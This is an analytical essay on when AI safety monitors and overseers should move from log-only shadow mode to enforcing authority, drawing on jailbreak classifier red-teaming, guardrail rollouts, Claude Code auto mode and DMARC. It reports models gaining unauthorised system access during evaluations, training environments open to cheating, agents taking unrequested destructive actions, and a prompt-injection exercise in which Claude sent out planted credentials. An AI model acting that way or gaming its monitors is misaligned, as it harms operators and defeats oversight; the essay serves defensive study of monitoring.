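Anthropic has run a much larger log-only trial of a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguard, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier called a probe, which uses very little compute, monitors every exchange by reading the internal activity of the model it protects. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, built on a small language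 model, also examines the exchange. The software then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, this system ran in shadow mode on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries.

The 5.5% figure is useful in its own right because the second classifier accounts for nearly all of the safeguard's running cost, and the share it has to examine depends on what real users ask. Cunningham and colleagues put the safeguard's cost at about one-fortieth the cost of an earlier version that used a larger classifier on everything.

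False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so even without labeling, the flag rate shows that they affected at most five queries in 10,000. The flag rate does not measure the safeguard's precision, since it would be the same whether 10 or 490 of the 500 flags were justified. Nor does it measure misses, since the 999,500 unflagged queries might include anywhere from zero to thousands of successful jailbreaks.

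Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries, including any harmful ones, that the system flagged, and the system refused none of them because it ran in shadow mode. If harmful queries are rare, the flag rate on harmless ones could be about 0.05% or much lower, depending on how many flags were justified.

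The summary also reports that the rate fell 87% from the 0.38% of Anthropic's first published system. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the previous generation and reported a rate of 0.073%. The fall from that rate is about a third.

Their evidence about misses came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious success if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

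| System | Production queries flagged | Red-team attempts | Serious successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers, no probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

An operator who compared these systems by flag rate alone would have chosen the version with two classifiers and no probe. The final system flagged more queries but had the lowest rate of successful attacks. Its lower rate is uncertain because it depends on a single success in about 1,736 hours. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 successes per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all the other systems. Attempts by the same person are also related, so the real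 uncertainty is greater.

The result also depends on who the attackers are. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the version with two classifiers and no probe. Experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A longer shadow deployment could not replace these attacks. Someone whose harmful request succeeds in shadow mode has no reason to look for a way around the safeguard. Once the safeguard starts blocking requests, determined users will search for its weaknesses, as the red team did. The shadow record is a better guide to the 0.05% of queries the safeguard would interrupt than to how well it would resist people trying to defeat it.

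### What shadow running adds to a sandbox test

Shadow running can find faults that a sandbox test misses, according to a simulation study by Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Governed Capability Evolution*, 2026). They tested new versions of a robot arm's skills, such as grasping and placing objects, rather than an overseer. Each new version ran first in a sandbox and then in shadow, where it received the same inputs as the current version while only the current version controlled the arm.

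The table gives the average number of faults found per repetition of the experiment. Policy drift here means that a new version proposed actions closer to or beyond the limits set by the robot's rules.

| Fault | Found in the sandbox | Found only in shadow running |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drift | 24 | 17 |
| Unstable retries | 0 | 8 |
| Stalls | 18 | A few |
| Problems recovering from failure | 6 | 0 |

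Shadow running accounted for 40% of all detections. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retries, which appeared only when a new version had to handle the timing of live input. Qin and colleagues estimated that the share of faulty versions caught would fall from 75% to about 67% without shadow running, and to about 58% without the sandbox. They calculated most of these figures from existing records and repeated only some of the runs, but the figures suggest that shadow running should supplement a sandbox test rather than replace it.

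The 40% figure is specific to this experiment. The "live" inputs came from another simulation, and the researchers built the faults into the new versions, so different faults would have changed the share. On a real robot, retries would also be harder to count in shadow mode, because a retry follows a failed action and the new version's actions never run.

PayPal routinely uses shadow mode on a much larger system. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes the gateway that connects more than 12,000 PayPal developers and hundreds of business applications to language models. Administrators can introduce new models and budgets through pilot programmes, whose controls can be set to off, shadow or authoritative.

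Most of these controls are spending limits and access lists, so there is rarely much doubt about whether a verdict is correct. Shadow mode is useful here because it shows how many people a new limit would stop. The gateway also keeps a running total of what each person spends on each model, so administrators can test a draft budget against past spending. Skipping these steps is risky because a new budget counts spending from the start of the current day, week or month, and anyone already over the limit would lose access as soon as it took effect.

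If the gateway fails to evaluate a spending rule, it logs the error in shadow mode but refuses the request in enforcing mode. An administrator who counted only the proposed blocks would therefore underestimate how many requests the new rule would stop.

The gateway also has a filter for personal and payment data. It combines fixed patterns with a trained model, so it is closer to an AI overseer than a spending limit is. PayPal's engineers say its accuracy varies with the type of data. They recommend shadow mode from experience but report no error rates for any control while it ran in that mode. Their account is therefore evidence that shadow mode is practical at this scale, but not that it predicts how a control will perform.

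### Monitors without the power to block

AI companies also run monitors on real work that an agent has already done. The recorded verdicts have some of the same weaknesses as a log-only record.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such monitoring of the company's internal coding agents. This monitoring did not fully cover evaluations, the tests that Anthropic and its partners run on new models. The company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners.

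The company then extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It also built a classifier for evaluations. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, for flaws such as opportunities to cheat. A person reviews each flagged environment. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and, in that time, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various problems.

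When reviewers wrongly dismiss valid flags, a monitor looks less precise than it is. If 30 of 100 flags are valid and reviewers dismiss ten of those 30, the measured precision is 20% instead of 30%. The developers might then make the monitor less sensitive to remove supposed false alarms that were real problems. A second person judging a random sample of the dismissed flags would reveal the error. Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

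In another case, Anthropic had no record of verdicts at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a fault that the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access to platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on these platforms stopped the biological-weapons classifiers from blocking anything. The same setting stopped the system from recording flags. If recording had stayed on, Anthropic would have had eleven months of log-only data.

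Because the transcripts had survived, Anthropic could review them with a new overseer, Claude Sonnet 5. The model read every message that people had sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web.

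This is reassuring about the conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged, but it leaves open how many harmful ones the model missed.

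## When should an overseer be given authority, and how much?

An operator should let an overseer enforce a kind of decision when its interventions would prevent more harm than its false alarms would cause, and when it would protect better than whatever it replaces. The log shows how many of the overseer's objections were justified, but the operator also needs reruns or a live trial to measure the effect of intervening, and has to judge how bad each kind of error is. The operator can grant authority for some decisions, keep logging the rest, and withdraw the authority later.

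### Setting the criteria before reading the log

An operator who reads the log before setting the criteria for promotion can nearly always find a reason to promote the overseer. If the precision is disappointing, the delays may look good, or the results may improve once the operator leaves out a difficult week. Repeated checking can also lead to a wrong promotion, even without bad intent. Suppose each monthly check has a 5% chance of passing an overseer that isn't good enough, and the operator promotes it the first time it passes. Over a year of independent checks, the chance of a wrong promotion is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Fixing the criteria and the decision date in advance prevents both problems.

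Criteria set in advance can still be too weak. An observer with every rule disabled would have met the conditions Wu set beforehand. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding process at Uber, where a language model checks whether requests to a customer-facing agent and the agent's replies fall within its job. A new version of the guardrail's rules must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of live traffic. Engineers don't test a change on the cases that prompted it, and they keep related conversations together so that near-copies don't appear in both the development and test sets. The new version then runs in shadow mode and in a limited rollout where its decisions are enforced, and a person must approve every activation. Pal and colleagues investigate cases where the shadow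 version disagrees with the active one, and count a disagreement as an error only after someone has judged the case.

The criteria for giving an overseer authority should apply to the unfavourable end of an uncertainty interval instead of the point estimate, because a small sample can't rule out a much higher error rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a test of Claude 5.5 models on code changes that look right but aren't, twenty repeats could only establish that the Opus model's verdicts flipped less than about 16% of the time. To establish a rate below 5%, an operator would need about 60 repeats without a flip. The study also set its false-alarm limits for 30 correct changes and kept them when the set grew to 35, which made them slightly more lenient. Writing the limits as rates avoids this problem.

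A limit on the harm an overseer lets through should be paired with a minimum for the legitimate work it approves. When Uber's engineers compared models for their guardrail, the smallest was faster than the model they chose and let through fewer of a general set of attacks (11% compared with 15%), so a limit on harm alone would have favoured it. But it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, whereas the chosen model approved 99% to 100%. A third model let through 7% of the attacks and approved at least 96% of legitimate requests, but it took 150 milliseconds per check, longer than Uber's limit allowed.

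The people who set the floor may misjudge what counts as acceptable. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recorded their rule engine's decisions on 150 constructed cases before two people independently labelled the cases. The engine allowed nothing that the annotators would have stopped, but of the 80 actions they considered acceptable, it sent 30 to human review. The developers' provisional labels had also been too cautious on 30 cases, so using them to judge the engine would have hidden much of the problem.

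The criteria should also require a test that the switch to enforcing mode works. Before promotion, Wu found that the setting meant to turn on enforcing mode had no effect. PayPal's gateway, described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, shows administrators the saved and enforced versions of the rules separately, so they can see whether a change is live. The warehouse operator could also send an empty robot into a blocked aisle to confirm that the overseer stops it.

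The operator also needs to test removing the overseer's authority. In the deployment sequence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the operator tests rollback and monitoring before full deployment. In the warehouse, testing rollback means switching the gate off while several robots are waiting after refusals and checking that they don't all move at once.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared by people and agents, lists further evidence for promotion, including overrides, incidents, cost and stability across shifts. It leaves out thresholds because they depend on the field, so an operator who collects all of this evidence may still have no rule for deciding on promotion.

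### The break-even for the warehouse

In the warehouse trial, reviewers found 60 justified objections and 340 false alarms. Let B be the average harm that a successful intervention averts, C the average cost of a false alarm, and r the share of justified interventions that work. Enforcing all 400 objections pays if

r × 60 × B > 340 × C,

which means that C/B must be below 60r/340, or about 0.18r.

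Suppose a harmful move costs $500 in damage and delay, and holding a robot needlessly costs $60 in late orders. C/B is then 0.12, so enforcing pays only if more than 68% of justified interventions work. If a needless hold costs $20, the threshold falls to 23%. The log alone cannot show whether the overseer meets the threshold, because it contains no value for r, the share of justified interventions that work.

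The formula assumes that only false alarms cause a loss. If every intervention causes a loss of C, including the justified ones, the total is 400C and the limit falls to 0.15r, which is the precision multiplied by r. C also has to include the runs that an interruption ruins, which accounted for most of the damage in the critic experiments by Vasudev and colleagues.

The interval on precision, 12% to 19%, puts the limit on C/B between about 0.14r and 0.23r. If reruns suggest that r is between 0.5 and 0.8, a cautious operator would use the low end of both ranges and require C/B to be below 0.07. The overseer meets that requirement if a needless hold costs $20 (a ratio of 0.04) but not if it costs $60.

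A larger uncertainty comes from the 310 objections that followed an earlier one in the same episode, since many of those situations might not arise under a retry gate. Counting only the 90 first objections, of which 36 were justified and 54 were not, would raise the limit to 0.67r. But that figure leaves out everything after the first refusal, including any further false alarms the refusal causes. The gap between 0.18r and 0.67r is a good reason to pay for reruns before deciding.

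The calculation leaves out the overseer's estimated 50 misses because those moves go ahead whether the overseer logs or enforces. They therefore do not affect the choice between the two modes, provided that staff stay as watchful as before.

### Enforcing only the most confident verdicts

The operator can enforce only some of the objections. The table divides the same 400 objections by risk score, using invented counts. Its figures are based on the assumptions that half of the justified interventions work, B is $500 and C is $60.

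| Objections enforced | Justified | False | C/B must be below | Net saving per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (score above 0.80) | 60 | 340 | 0.18r | −$5,400 |
| Score above 0.90 | 50 | 150 | 0.33r | $3,500 |
| Score above 0.95 | 40 | 50 | 0.80r | $7,000 |
| Score above 0.99 | 15 | 5 | 3.0r | $3,450 |

Enforcing everything loses money, while enforcing only scores above 0.95 saves $7,000. The strictest threshold has the best ratio of justified objections to false ones, but it saves less because it excludes 25 justified interventions, worth $6,250 at these costs, along with 45 false alarms that would cost only $2,700. A band of scores is worth enforcing if its justified interventions save more than its false alarms cost.

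The best of four thresholds on one log will tend to look better than it is, so the operator should confirm the choice on new episodes. The table also assumes that r is the same in every band, but it may vary, because a high score means that trouble is likely, and some of the episodes most certain to go wrong can't be rescued. The operator can check this by rerunning a sample from each band.

Improving the overseer may be better than restricting it. If telling it that aisle 6 is wide enough for two robots removes 200 false alarms, enforcing all the remaining objections would save $6,600. That is nearly as much as the best threshold would save, and it keeps all 60 justified interventions.

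### What the overseer replaces

So far the alternative has been the routing policy running unchecked, but there is often a better one. For example, a fixed rule of one robot per narrow aisle could make 45 of the 60 justified objections unnecessary. The overseer would then add only 15 justified interventions, and if its false alarms stayed the same, C/B would have to be below 0.04r. The case for promoting the overseer would be much weaker even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

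An overseer that misses 45% of harmful actions is still a good replacement for a person who approves nearly everything, though not for a careful inspector. When an overseer replaces a person, its misses must be counted because the person might have caught those actions. Operators therefore need to measure the existing safeguard on the same cases, though few do so.

### Anthropic's August 2026 comparison with human approval

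Anthropic made such a comparison before turning on Claude Code's auto mode by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

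Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point over auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

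Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

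The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. The planted commands were also easy cases for a classifier. In Anthropic's March evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, and Ji and colleagues found far more misses when a request was vague about its targets. People might do better or worse on such cases, but the August experiment did not include them.

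The testers had little to lose, and developers protecting their own code might read prompts more carefully. But they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode, so the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic cites one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't support either claim without a judgement on whether those blocks were justified.

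The comparison of real sessions is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their tasks and experience. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions depend on how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged 2 in 1,000 manual sessions and 6 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in about 13 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 14 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher overall rate whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

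The results are strong evidence that routine permission prompts are a weak safeguard against obvious dangers, and moderate evidence that auto mode is safer in ordinary use. They do not show that people review everything poorly. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people should keep reviewing the kinds of decisions they actually read.

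### Giving authority in parts

Auto mode has limited authority. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude cannot make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company, even if the user asks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans but initially left it optional for large companies. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

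How much authority an overseer should have also depends on how much damage is still possible when it is wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance of a failure from the most damage it could do, and recommends limiting the damage through the environment, such as by keeping credentials out of an agent's reach. Some failures are hard for an overseer to detect. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine instructions, and Claude sent out the planted credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the network connection would have kept the credentials from being sent out, whatever the classifier decided.

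The same reasoning applies to the overseer's own powers. The warehouse operator could let it hold a robot for one decision but not halt a batch. That reduces C, so the overseer can qualify with lower precision.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a way to grant authority skill by skill. Each of an agent's skills has its own tier:

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
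|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Watch people work and produce nothing | Guides what it learns |
| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every one |
| Draft | Propose outputs for use | Approves each before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill | Steps in for exceptions |

Leaving the observe-only tier requires only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions also need evidence. If cₜ is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in the current batch, and τ is a fixed limit, the skill moves up only if

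cₜ < cₜ₋₃, cₜ ≤ τ, and a person has recorded an authorisation.

If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass that scoring. The system automatically lowers a skill's tier when its correction rate or its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs gets too high. To regain its tier, the skill needs new evidence and a new authorisation.

An overseer could likewise have different tiers for different kinds of verdict. The warehouse operator might let it enforce refusals at aisle entries, send its objections at the loading bay to a supervisor, and only log its objections to tight turns. Treating promotion and demotion differently makes sense when a wrong promotion can cause damage but a wrong demotion mostly wastes time.

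As written, the promotion rule has two faults. A skill that needed no corrections from the start could never advance, because its correction rate could not fall. A mediocre skill that never changed would still appear to improve nearly half the time by chance. It would work better to compare an upper bound on the correction rate with τ. If a batch of 50 outputs needed no corrections, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, so 50 outputs are too few to show that the rate is below 2%.

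Weber and Taneja also acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend periodic seeded checks. In the warehouse, for example, a supervisor could slip 30 moves already known to be harmful into the review queue. If the reviewer caught all 30, the supervisor could be 95% confident that the reviewer misses less than about 10% of harmful moves of that kind.

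Their pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, a language model scored the answers, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The tiers are a sensible design, but there is no evidence that they lead to better decisions.

Such evidence is rare more generally. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running online services, audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes on their own within set limits. Neither of those two had a measured effect on live services. According to the survey, there is less evidence for systems with more authority because testing their actions live exposes the service to the errors being studied. The best evidence it found came from Narya, an older system that predicts failures and chooses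 from a small set of preventive steps. Its developers compared it with alternatives over 15 months of live operation. The survey predicts that greater authority will come as many narrow permissions rather than one broad one, and it recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check.

### The cost of never promoting

An overseer in log-only mode can't do any harm, but every justified objection it logs is a harmful action that went ahead. At the 0.95 threshold, the warehouse gives up $7,000 for every 1,000 episodes it waits. Running another 1,000 episodes would narrow the intervals by about 30%, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra precision might change the decision. Promoting the overseer too early costs $5,400 per 1,000 episodes if the operator enforces every objection, and the operator can stop enforcing them after a few weeks. A longer trial is justified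 where one wrong stop could drop a load on somebody, because that mistake can't be reversed.

Email provides measurements of how often people never move from logging to enforcement. DMARC is a standard that lets a domain's owner tell receiving mail servers what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail authentication. The owner can ask servers to reject them, treat them as spam, or do nothing and send reports. The last setting is a log-only mode. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting there, so that owners can find legitimate mail that would fail the checks, with rejection as the goal.

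They scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 51.2% of valid DMARC records asked servers to take no action on failing mail from the domain or its subdomains. In 15.5%, the owner had not asked for reports either, so failures were neither acted on nor reported to the owner. Of the 19,625 domains that were monitoring with reports in April, 1,257 were asking servers by December to at least treat all failing mail as spam, and another 968 were asking them to reject it. Together, 11% had moved beyond monitoring in eight months. If that rate stayed constant, half would still be monitoring after nearly four years.

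Länge and colleagues counted 80 domains whose owners switched from monitoring to enforcement, using the spam setting, and went back to monitoring within the eight months. The scans cannot show whether lost mail was the reason.

A larger and later count had a similar result. Berezin found in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that 46.9% of the 458,467 domains publishing a DMARC record in July 2026 enforced it on all their mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, neither blocked anything nor asked for reports. Internet Society Pulse counted 64.0% of publishing domains as enforcing, which still leaves over a third in monitoring mode.

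Berezin attributes part of the plateau to a rule that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024, which required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but accepted one that enforces nothing. Similarly, if a regulator or customer requires a company to have an AI overseer but doesn't require that the overseer be allowed to act, the company could leave it in log-only mode permanently. Incentives may also contribute, because a domain owner who enforces the policy risks losing their own mail, while much of the benefit goes to the people who would have received the forgeries. A company whose overseer would mainly protect outsiders is in a similar position.

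DMARC also allows an owner to enforce a policy on a chosen percentage of messages. Länge and colleagues advise against this because an attacker can send more messages. An agent can likewise retry. If a gate enforces a random half of its objections, an agent that proposes the same harmful action five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Random enforcement for a limited period is useful for measuring the effect of intervening, but as partial authority it protects much less than enforcing every objection of one kind.

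The operator should set an end date before a log-only period begins. On that date, the operator gives the overseer authority over at least some decisions, changes it and starts a new trial, or switches it off and saves the expense. Extending the trial should require a stated reason, such as a confidence interval that still includes values on both sides of the limit.

### What should send an overseer back to log-only mode

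The survey of online services treats promotion as a reversible decision about a system in its surroundings, not a lasting property of a model. It recommends revoking promotion when the evidence, the interface or the range of situations changes materially. Replacing the acting policy's model is an obvious example, but a new sensor feed or a rearranged warehouse may matter as much. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest that before restoring an updated overseer's authority, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same cases and inspect every decision that differs, which is quicker than reading the changes to the rules.

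Gradual decline needs a numerical trigger. Suppose the warehouse runs 100 episodes a week and enforces objections scoring above 0.95, so it expects about five false alarms a week. If the software demotes the overseer at ten or more in a week, chance alone would trigger it about once in 31 weeks, and a doubling of the false-alarm rate would trigger it after about two weeks on average. With a trigger of 12, accidental demotions would fall to about one in 180 weeks, but detecting a doubling would take over three weeks. (These figures assume that false alarms occur independently. If they cluster, accidental demotions will be more common.)

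Once the overseer is enforcing its decisions, the operator can still collect some evidence on whether its objections are justified by allowing a small random share of the low-risk actions it objects to and recording what happens.

If an overseer starts to miss more harmful actions, returning it to log-only mode would let through the ones it still catches, because it blocks nothing in that mode. It is better to restrict the acting policy or bring back the earlier safeguard. Returning the overseer to log-only mode makes sense only if a stronger safeguard takes its place.

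A plan for withdrawing an overseer's authority has to name what takes over. Auto mode returns to manual approval. Uber's engineers restore the previous version of the guardrail's rules. Qin and colleagues distinguish three responses to a faulty component: removing it at once, returning it to sandbox or shadow testing, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. The warehouse operator could keep the overseer's authority over aisle entries, return its other verdicts to log-only mode, and slow the robots until the cause of the fault is known. If the company has since given the floor supervisors other work, nobody is there to take over, and the operator may have to stop the robots instead.
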